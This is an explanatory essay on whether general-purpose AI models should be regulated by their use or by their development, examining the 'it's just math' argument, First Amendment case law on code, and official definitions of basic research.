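# Should general-purpose AI models be regulated by use or by development? The "it's just math" argument and the regulation of basic science

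## What the dispute over use and development is about

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting text, writing code or answering chemistry questions, and companies can build it into many different products. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about what legal rules on these models should cover. Some want only use-based regulation, which governs what people and firms do with an AI system. Others also want development-based regulation, which governs how a company builds, tests, secures or releases a model.

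In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued for regulating only the use of AI. The California Legislature took the opposite view later that year in *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on frontier models, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The legislators wrote that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "in their development and deployment of frontier models".

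### The life of a model

Suppose a company trains a model, a software firm later builds it into a program for sorting job applications, and a scammer uses the same model to write phishing messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the path from raw data to finished product into six stages, which overlap in practice.

The company first collects and cleans the training data, and may filter out harmful material or dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to reduce its mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. Engineers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations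 used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model behaves as specified. By this point, the company's engineers may already be using the model in their daily work. A developer's use of its own model before or without public release is called internal deployment.

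If the company releases the model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter. A model needs other software around it before most people can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. In the hiring example, the software firm builds the hiring program around the model, and an employer buys the program and uses it to sort real applicants. The developer meanwhile collects feedback and keeps updating the model.

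A legislature could regulate at any of these points. It could restrict the training data, require permission before pre-training, require tests before release, make the employer check the program for bias, or punish the swindler. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) identify seven groups that a rule could target, from chip designers and cloud computing providers to end users.

### Triggers and timing

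Development-based rules differ in what brings a company under them. Model-based rules apply because of a property of the model, such as its training compute. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers have further duties at 10^25 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of expecting to reach it.

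Entity-based regulation uses a property of the company as its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who favour this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Legislators can also combine model and company triggers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 covers developers of frontier models and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly gross revenue.

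A trigger determines only which companies a rule covers. Their obligations are set separately, so one large model could bring a company under a statute that also governs how it vets new staff or guards its trade secrets.

Timing is also a separate question. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish interventions that prevent harm from those that respond to it. Licences and tests before release are mainly preventive, while incident reports and orders to take content down are mainly responsive. Liability does both, because a court awards compensation after the harm and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful beforehand.

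Rules on use and rules on development can each apply before or after harm, so a proposal to "regulate use" leaves open when the rule should apply. A law that requires employers to check a hiring program for bias before using it regulates use before harm occurs. A victim who sues a developer for careless testing relies on a rule about development that applies after harm.

### Six sample rules

The example of the hiring program and the swindler is enough to place six rules that recur in the debate.

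| Rule | Who must comply | Point in the model's life | Use or development | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prosecution | The swindler | Use of the finished product | Use | After |
| Impact assessment | The employer | Use in hiring | Use | Before |
| Pre-release test | The developer | Between post-training and release | Development | Before |
| Duty to secure weights | The developer | From pre-training onwards | Development | Before |
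| Incident reporting | The developer, or the firm that runs the application | Any | Either | After one incident, in the hope of preventing the next |
| Licence to train | The developer | Before pre-training | Development | Before |

The fraud prosecution needs no AI law. A prosecutor charges the swindler under the ordinary fraud statute, whoever or whatever composed the messages.

An impact assessment is a written study of how an AI system could affect the people it is used on. Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators were actively considering until mid-March 2025, would have required an impact assessment and a risk management plan wherever an AI system could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance or education. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the bill as the most prominent American proposal for use-based regulation, although it would have applied to developers and distributors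 as well as employers.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The European Union requires cybersecurity protection for the most compute-intensive models throughout their life. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission counts that life from the first large pre-training run, so partly trained models need protection too.

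Incident reporting is the hardest of the six to classify. Curl and Rozenshtein list it both among rules for model developers and among rules for firms that run applications. European law is similarly unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The definition lists results such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. A theft of model weights from a developer's server might lead to none of these for months.

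A licence to train is the earliest of the six and the most restrictive, because developers may not start without permission. Weaker duties can apply at the same point. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*), which is a form of registration and much less restrictive than a licence.

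### Release and internal deployment

Release is the last step of development, and it makes everyone else's use possible. In a16z's *What counts as an AI startup*, Guido Appenzeller of a16z would leave researchers alone and regulate once a product reaches the market and "you can talk about use". A test that a company must pass before selling the product falls on the boundary between development and use. The test exists for users' sake, but it counts as a rule on development because it binds the developer before anyone outside has used the model.

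The form of release also matters. A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own machines, so it can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the company publishes the weights instead, users can remove the safeguards more easily. The company also cannot recall the weights, so the decision to release them is its last chance to control how the model is used.

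Internal deployment is even harder to classify as use or development, because a company may use one AI system to develop the next. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Apollo's earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies developing them. Kwon and Casper write that staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or start new training runs.

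An internal model can also move from experiment to routine use without any single event marking the change. Engineers can come to depend on it gradually, whereas an outside customer gets access on a particular day.

Legislators have drawn the line between development and use in different places. According to Kwon and Casper, as of January 2026 the California and New York laws both defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both laws also put separate duties on developers who use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defined "extensively". A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit non-compliant deployment only once a system leaves the developer's custody. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. Apollo Research concludes that internal deployment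 therefore falls under the Act in most cases, but considers the question open.

A supporter of use-only regulation could accept rules on internal deployment, reasoning that a developer who deploys a model internally is its user. Perault's essay does not discuss this case.

### "Use only" does not mean "unregulated"

People often confuse the use-only position with a wish to leave AI unregulated. a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast on policy for startups, has a segment on how the slogan "regulate use, not development" is misinterpreted. Perault writes that the law makes no exceptions for AI and that prosecutors should hold offenders to account whether or not they used it. On this view, a bank could not answer a discrimination claim by saying that software had made the decision. The firm's roadmap for federal legislation, as described in notes to an episode of AI + a16z (2026),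 also includes the principle that AI should not excuse wrongdoing.

He does not oppose every new law either. Ten days after the essay appeared, he gave an interview headlined *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (Marketplace, 2025). In it, he criticised the state-by-state approach to AI law and asked regulators to stay far away from model development.

Use-only regulation can be light or heavy. HB 1709 would have placed duties on many ordinary businesses before anyone was harmed. Perault recommends lighter rules on use, mostly laws already in force, which prosecutors and agencies enforce after someone breaks them. On a Lawfare podcast, he brought up the burden of impact assessments, which make companies judge harmful uses "way downstream".

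### Perault's argument and its premises

Perault published the essay on 27 January 2025, as state legislatures were convening for new sessions. He writes that no single law regulates how manufacturers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. In his account, Congress helped the internet grow in the 1990s without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data, or the protocols behind websites and email. Lawmakers instead regulated the browsers and websites that people used directly. Similarly, he writes, the law punishes a person who injures someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how hammers are made.

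He describes bills that sort models by "the math that is used to create them" as an attempt to regulate "the science of AI". He argues that such bills hurt startups most. Unlike a large company, a startup cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, and it already has to find computing power and skilled staff. If only a few large companies can afford to build models, consumers will have fewer products to choose from. Consumers gain no protection in return, because a criminal who commits fraud with AI is liable whether or not a rule governs how engineers build models.

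He would rather see governments spend on enforcement. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need better ways to share information. Any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and its benefits should exceed its costs, including harm to competition.

A year later, Perault and two colleagues restated the position in AI + a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* and tied it to marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. They argue that policymakers should focus on harmful uses until marginal risk is better understood, and that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade, and quickly outdated.

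Written out as premises, the case for use-only regulation runs as follows.

1. A model is mathematics.
2. Building a model is basic research, that is, work done to gain new knowledge with no particular application in view. Perault writes of "science" and never uses the term "basic research", so this premise is a reconstruction. Appenzeller comes closer to it when he says, "Don't regulate the scientists and researchers".
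3. The law does not regulate basic research, and it does not regulate how people make general-purpose tools.
4. Harm occurs only when somebody uses a model.
5. Existing law already covers harmful use.
6. Rules on development cost more than they achieve.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should act against harmful uses and leave development alone. The claims about mathematics, research and tools support it by precedent: the law should leave models free because it has left similar things free. The claims about harm and existing law are meant to show that rules on development are unnecessary, because every harm has a user behind it and existing law already covers every such user. The claim that rules on development would do more damage than they prevent does not depend on the others. Someone could accept it while granting that a model is more than mathematics and that some harms escape existing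 law.

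## Does it matter that a model is mathematics?

Perault's premise that a model is mathematics is better known as "it's just math", and people mean at least three things by it. Some mean that a model is too abstract to hurt anyone. Some mean that a government cannot restrict models without restricting thought or speech. Others mean that nobody can contain mathematics once people know it, so restrictions would fail even if they were justified. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person could reject one and accept the others.

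### Whether mathematics can be dangerous

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, is well known for the "it's just math" argument. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, quotes his March 2024 post: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". A year earlier, he had called regulation of AI, adding "math" in brackets, "the foundation of a new totalitarianism".

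Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded to the "it's just math" argument at a San Francisco conference in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, saying that a neuron also fires and sums up calculations. By that reasoning, he said, nobody should have been afraid of Hitler either, because the whole universe is math.

Amodei's reply refutes the idea that mathematics is harmless, because a description that fits everything cannot separate dangerous things from safe ones. But Andreessen does not claim in either of his posts that mathematics is harmless. He is writing about what a government restricts when it restricts AI, and the comparison with the brain does not address that. Amodei also conceded that the models of 2024 were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. He expected the danger to become clearer with agents, systems that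 carry out tasks on their own at a person's request. Both men had business interests in the outcome. Andreessen's firm had invested in scores of AI companies, and Anthropic had backed California's vetoed SB 1047.

A month before the conference, a former regulatory lawyer answered the brain objection in the Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024). He describes current AI systems as, roughly, many layers of statistical regression with a very large number of estimated parameters. He argues that the law should treat brains and models alike, by acting at the level where harm appears, and does not conclude that models are harmless. Nobody proposes a "National Synapse Committee" to prevent fraud, because no neuroscientist could say which arrangement of synapses to forbid. Criminal law and securities law deal with what people do, and he thinks regulators know no more about governing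 linear algebra than about governing synapses.

That is a good objection to a law about a model's internal arithmetic, but few development-based rules regulate the arithmetic. A pre-release test examines what the model does when someone runs it, and a duty to secure weights concerns servers and staff. The essay's own example of a well-aimed law is the federal ban on possessing or transporting listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, with narrow exceptions for research. That ban also takes effect before anyone is hurt. The lawyer objects more to vague definitions than to early intervention. He approves of the ban because its list is precise, whereas the federal definition of AI is so loose that it would cover the autocorrect in Microsoft Word.

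He also objects to thresholds based on training compute, which he compares to policing wire fraud by an office building's electricity use. The comparison holds only if training compute is as poor a guide to a model's danger as electricity use is to fraud, which is a factual question about how well the trigger works. A law that applies above 10^26 training operations does not forbid any equation.

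### A theorem, an algorithm, a file and a running system

Part of the confusion comes from using "math" for several things. A theorem states a fact, and an algorithm gives a procedure. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, explained a similar difference in a declaration in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), a case about encryption software. The square root of X is the number that, multiplied by itself, gives X. This is a fact about square roots, but it doesn't include a procedure for finding one.

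An ancient method attributed to Heron of Alexandria finds the square root of a number X. You guess a number, divide X by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat with that average as the new guess. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. A teacher can explain the method in a minute, and a programmer can write it in a dozen lines.

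The algorithms that train a model are longer, but engineers also write, read and teach them. The weights are different because training produces them, and no engineer chose them one by one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that even the researchers who study the inside of models largely do not understand how the models work.

A file of weights does nothing until someone makes it part of a running system. Once connected to a web browser, an email account or a company's servers, that system can send messages and delete files. It is mathematics in the same sense that an aircraft's autopilot is, which is no reason to treat it like a theorem.

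An undated advocacy page, *AI as a Statistical Process*, makes a better argument, based on AI's resemblance to older statistical methods. Governments have long left those methods alone and dealt with errors or misuse where they cause harm. A firm that trades by algorithm, for instance, is responsible for its losses and for obeying the law. This has been true even of expensive systems, such as the American government's weather-forecasting system, where an upgrade cost about half a billion dollars in 2020.

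These precedents show that a calculation needs no special law merely because it is large. They are less helpful for general-purpose models. A weather forecast affects the world mainly through the people who read it. A trading program acts by itself, but the firm that runs it also decides what it is for. The developer of a general-purpose model supplies it to thousands of firms and cannot know everything they will use it for.

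### Code as speech in American courts

The claim about speech has much more legal support. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and American courts have held that computer code can be speech. *AI as a Statistical Process* relies on this when it equates limits on distributing models with limits on distributing protected software.

Protection does not rule out regulation, however. Courts apply different tests to different restrictions:

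- A prior restraint stops people from publishing in advance, through a court order or a licensing requirement. Courts presume that it is unconstitutional.
- A content-based rule restricts speech because of what it conveys. It must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test known as strict scrutiny.
- A content-neutral rule has some other purpose, such as limiting noise at night. It must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, which is intermediate scrutiny.

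The leading cases concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations and in two short programs in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him that he needed an export licence to publish it. After he sued, the department exempted the paper but still required a licence for the code.

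Two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. They had "no doubt" that if the government required mathematicians to obtain a licence before publishing equations, courts would have to examine the scheme as a prior restraint. Of the rulings discussed here, this one comes closest to supporting Andreessen's claim.

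The judges also stressed that their decision was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and added that "Much of it surely is not." They struck down the licensing scheme because it applied to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion, and lacked firm deadlines and court review. They expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component and compiled the program.

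Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but thought most people want encryption code for what it does. He compared it to a tool for building an encryption machine. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, saw merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. Instead, the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Later courts have cited the withdrawn opinion's reasoning, but the opinion does not bind them.

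In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They considered the code's function relevant at the next stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The judges did not decide whether it had shown this, and sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules on encryption had since changed.

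In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued to keep DeCSS off the internet because the program unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, which the law forbade. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, and noted that the First Amendment also covers mathematical formulae and musical scores. But it rejected the comparison with a blueprint or a recipe, because a cook must understand a recipe and act on it before it produces anything, while code can produce its effect after "a single click of a mouse". According to FindLaw's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a content-neutral law may forbid people to post code that gives unauthorised access to copyrighted works.

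The same court had gone further a year earlier in a case about Recurrence, a program that signalled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The judges let the government require the sellers to register, because customers were meant to obey the program mechanically rather than weigh its advice. An AI agent that places the trades itself would leave even less room for anyone's judgement, so this case is a better precedent for agents than Bernstein's.

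### What the cases mean for licensing models

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, apply this case law to licences for training or releasing models and to secrecy rules for AI research. They favour restricting dangerous models, so their doubts that such restrictions are legal deserve particular attention.

They expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, discuss and refine them. They expect less protection for weights, which instruct a machine rather than convey ideas between people. They compare weights to object code and read the *Bernstein* judges as having denied it protection, but the judges left that question open. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit even observed that experienced programmers can and often do read object code, and that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be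 a novel.

Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but it has to rest on what weights do and on how little anyone can understand by reading them. People don't use parameters to explain ideas to each other. A developer challenging a ban on open-weight release would probably answer that researchers study published weights to learn how models work. A court could accept that and still uphold the ban because of what the model can do, as the *Corley* judges did with DeCSS.

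A licence to release a model would be what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. If the First Amendment applies, such a licence generally requires clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The encryption rules failed several of these requirements. *Bernstein* is therefore more useful for drafting a licensing law than for showing that Congress cannot pass one.

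But Congress would have to act first. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could restrict the release of models on its own authority after recent Supreme Court decisions limiting the power of federal agencies. The new regulator would also be slow unless Congress exempted it from normal rulemaking procedure. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more.

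How strictly a court would examine safety tests is less certain. Four law professors discussed the question on a conference panel, *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024). Eugene Volokh argued that safety rules for language models are almost always about content, because lawmakers worry about what the model will tell people. That would usually mean strict scrutiny. Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a court might treat a model as a tool for producing speech, like a typewriter, and apply the looser test. Volokh replied that the test depends on why the government is restricting something, whether or not it is a tool.

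Volokh's argument is strong when a regulator objects to a model's answer, such as a racist essay or instructions for a bomb. It is weaker against a duty to protect weights from theft, which has nothing to do with any message, or a test of whether an agent will break into a computer. Mark and Scher call such testing an attempt to contain conduct, but concede that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw when a model does almost everything by producing text.

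Mark and Scher think some rules could survive even strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups "material support", even though the support in question was training in law and peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a similar argument more readily about biological weapons than about humans losing control of AI.

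More recent rulings have mostly followed the *Corley* approach. Mark and Scher cite two from 2022. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the copyright statute behind *Corley*, and a Delaware court upheld limits on distributing code for making untraceable guns. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software is speech.

### Secret science

The strongest precedent for restricting knowledge itself comes from nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data". It now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Such information is "born secret", meaning it belongs to the category from the moment someone produces it, even if no official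 has marked it as classified. This applies whether the author works for the government, a company or a university.

A court tested this rule against the First Amendment in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that a weapon able to destroy everyone would also end free speech. A newspaper then printed a letter containing the sources for the bomb's development, and the government dropped the case before any higher court reviewed the decision.

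The hydrogen-bomb case shows that American law has treated scientific information as too dangerous to print, but only rarely. The usual test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To block publication, the government must show that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher call a ban on publishing AI research a classic prior restraint, which would have to pass this test. They doubt that speculative risks, even very grave ones, would be enough. In the hydrogen-bomb case, the government could point to what such bombs had already done.

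For most science, official policy favours openness. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the directive tells the government to use classification. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university paper on a new training method would easily qualify, but a company that keeps its methods and weights secret would have trouble showing that its work does. NSDD-189 is also executive policy, which Congress can override.

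In a December 2024 interview on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*, Andreessen described meetings about AI with members of the Biden administration. He said they told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has disputed Andreessen's account of the meetings.

Whatever the officials said, they would have needed new legislation, because the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear data and Mark and Scher find no existing authority for a comparable scheme covering AI research. Even with a new statute, the government would have had to defend each ban on publication under the Pentagon Papers test. Andreessen's fear is a reasonable objection to born-secret mathematics, but it is much less relevant to a law that requires a company to test a model or secure its servers.

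### Encryption and the problem of containment

People who say that mathematics cannot be contained usually have encryption in mind. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, lists attempts to "regulate math" beside attempts to put backdoors into phones or cryptography, and says that such policies have failed every time (Casado, 2024, *a16z partner Martin Casado*).

Until 1996 the State Department controlled exports of encryption software under its munitions rules. President Clinton then moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed a licence for nearly every destination except Canada. Officials restricted these exports because American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications, and strong encryption would help armies, terrorists and drug traffickers hide theirs.

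These rules defined "export" so broadly that a programmer who posted encryption code on the internet was exporting it unless he took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Other software could escape control if it came from fundamental research or if foreign suppliers already offered it, but encryption software could not. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or pass it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

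The export rules could produce absurd results. A printed book containing encryption code needed no licence, but the same text on a floppy disk did. The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, the law professor who brought the *Junger* case, that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version.

Bernstein designed Snuffle partly to expose another gap in the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that nobody can work back from, and many were public. Snuffle showed how to turn one into an encryption system, with source code that filled fewer than four printed pages. A graduate student could therefore use uncontrolled parts to build something the government was trying to control.

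Commercial pressure did much to loosen the rules. Shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online, and American software companies complained that foreign rivals could sell it freely while they could not. The courts added to the pressure. In May 1999, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* predicted that the *Bernstein* ruling, if it survived, would force the government to rethink its whole approach. The ruling did not survive, but the Commerce Department relaxed the rules in January 2000 anyway. Even then, most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence, as the Sixth Circuit noted that year.

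### Training a frontier model is not like publishing Snuffle

In the 1990s, anyone who obtained a working encryption program could run it on an ordinary computer. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware, so even someone who fully understands a published training method cannot repeat the run at home. The Good Science Project essay reports that training the largest Llama model of 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and more than 16,000 specialised chips, worth perhaps $400 million.

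A large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are much harder to hide than four pages of code, so governments have something to regulate that they lacked with encryption. Casado grants that export restrictions on computer chips have had limited but "likely positive" results for the United States. This doesn't contradict his argument, since chips are not mathematics, but it is a reason not to assume that every rule on frontier training will fail because encryption controls did.

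Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can alter them, as the AI researcher Jeremy Howard has argued, or pass them on, as people did with the DVD decryption program DeCSS.

The trial judge in the *Corley* litigation considered this kind of spread. He wrote that when copying a book required a printing press, a publisher could trace copies to their source and stop them there, but every recipient of DeCSS could make perfect copies and send them around the world. He concluded that the law could act when someone first distributed the program, without waiting for a viewer to misuse it, and the appeal judges adopted his reasoning. By the same reasoning, the claim that nobody can contain mathematics is a reason to decide whether a model is safe before releasing its weights.

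The comparison with encryption could become more accurate over time. Mark and Scher point to research suggesting that better algorithms may allow AI development on less specialised hardware. The programmer John Carmack, quoted in the Good Science Project essay, thinks that the code for an AI with general intelligence will probably run to tens of thousands of lines, and that the missing insights might fit "on the back of an envelope". If he is right, a rule tied to large data centres would miss the most important development. Such a rule also does nothing about training in other countries unless governments can check on one another.

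Even without a breakthrough, the cost of reaching a given level of capability may fall until many more groups can afford it. A rule on large training runs would then delay the spread of that capability without preventing it, but delay can still be valuable. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it for key experiments. A history of classification quoted by Mark and Scher suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had known the American result.

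## Is training a frontier model basic research?

Neither Perault nor Appenzeller defines the kind of research he wants lawmakers to leave alone. Governments have had to define it to compile statistics on research spending and to exempt some research from export controls. Their definitions are a fairly neutral test of the claim that building a model is basic research, because governments did not write them to settle the argument over AI.

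### Two official definitions

Statisticians use the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It divides research and development (R&D) into three types:

- Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim.
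- Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to create or improve products or processes.

All R&D must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Statisticians distinguish between types of R&D mainly by how people expect to use the results. They can also consider how soon anyone could apply the results and how wide the range of possible applications is.

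In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves under various conditions is doing basic research. Adjusting one of those reactions to produce a polymer with particular properties is applied research. Scaling up that reaction and working out how to manufacture the polymer is experimental development.

American export law uses a different test, set out in a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Its definition of fundamental research expressly includes mathematics and is close to the one in NSDD-189, Reagan's 1985 directive. To qualify, research must be of a kind whose results are ordinarily published, and the researchers must have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions on those results. If they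 intend to publish the resulting technology or software, the export rules do not apply to it.

A practical aim does not disqualify the work. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication counts whether or not a journal accepts it. Sponsors may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it does not reveal their own secrets. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns its staff that they lose the exemption if they let a sponsor approve publication or restrict the team by citizenship. If a company decides to keep its results proprietary, the export rules apply to them again, although it may not need a licence for every export.

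The two tests can therefore give opposite answers. A company's secret work in pure mathematics could count as basic research under the statistical definition but not as fundamental research under export rules. A published paper on cheaper batteries could count as fundamental research but not as basic research.

### Five kinds of AI work

Neither the manual nor the export rule mentions the five activities below, so these classifications are inferences from the definitions.

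| Activity | Type of R&D | Fundamental research for export purposes? |
|---|---|---|
| University study of scaling laws | Basic | Yes, if the researchers are free to publish |
| Interpretability work on a small model | Basic, or applied if it has a practical aim | Yes, on the same condition |
| Commercial frontier training run | Experimental development | No, if the company keeps the results secret |
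| Reinforcement learning of agents with tools | Any of the three, but usually experimental development in a company | Depends on whether the researchers mean to publish |
| A company's use of a model to build its successor | Experimental development | No, if the company keeps the results secret |

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as the model gets larger or trains on more data. A university group might train twenty models of different sizes, measure each one's error L, and fit a curve such as L = a + b/N^c, where N is the number of weights and a, b and c are constants estimated from the results. The group's aim is to find the formula and understand why it holds. This is close to one of the OECD manual's examples of basic research, a study of the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data. A company could fit the same curve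 to decide how large its next product should be, and that would be applied research.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's calculations produce its answers. They often choose a small model because it is cheaper and easier to study. If they only want to understand how it stores facts, their work is basic research. If they are building a tool that a developer requested to detect false answers in its chatbot, their work is applied research.

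A commercial frontier run resembles the last stage of the polymer example. The developer has already tested its methods in smaller experiments and is scaling them up to make something it can sell. The run differs from basic research because the developer expects a product. Its high cost does not distinguish it, since governments also spend heavily on basic research in particle physics.

Part of a frontier training run may not even count as R&D. The manual says that when a costly prototype also provides an ordinary service, as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations does, statisticians should count only the extra cost that comes from the experimental part. A model that goes on to serve paying customers is similar.

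Most commercial runs also fail the export test, because developers keep so much private. Even an open-weight release can leave out a lot. In a16z's discussion of AI startups, Appenzeller points out that a startup can download an open model without learning how much computation went into it. In Europe, developers must publish a summary of their training content, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they give regulators the details of the model's architecture and training process only on request.

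The export test is a poor guide to danger. It favours openness, so a company that published the weights of a dangerous model would have a better claim to the exemption than one that kept them private. That makes sense for a rule meant to protect scientific exchange, but a safety regulator would often want the opposite.

Training agents by reinforcement learning is the hardest activity to classify. An agent attempts a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and a program scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A university group might do this to find out when skills learned on one task carry over to another, which is basic research. A company that uses the same algorithm to improve a coding assistant is doing experimental development.

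When a company uses its current model to write code and run experiments for the next one, the purpose is again to make a product. The OECD manual's 2015 definition of R&D also requires human creativity and the contribution of at least one researcher, so a project that a model planned and ran without human direction would not count as R&D. Statisticians may well revise the definition, but for now the argument that regulation should spare scientists is an odd defence of such a project, because no scientist is doing the work.

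### The case for calling it science

Supporters of the label can still make a serious case. Developers test hypotheses with controlled experiments and cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Academics and open-source groups use many of the same techniques as large companies. The OECD manual also acknowledges that organisations rarely separate the three types of R&D. The same staff may do all three, and discoveries during product development can feed back into basic research.

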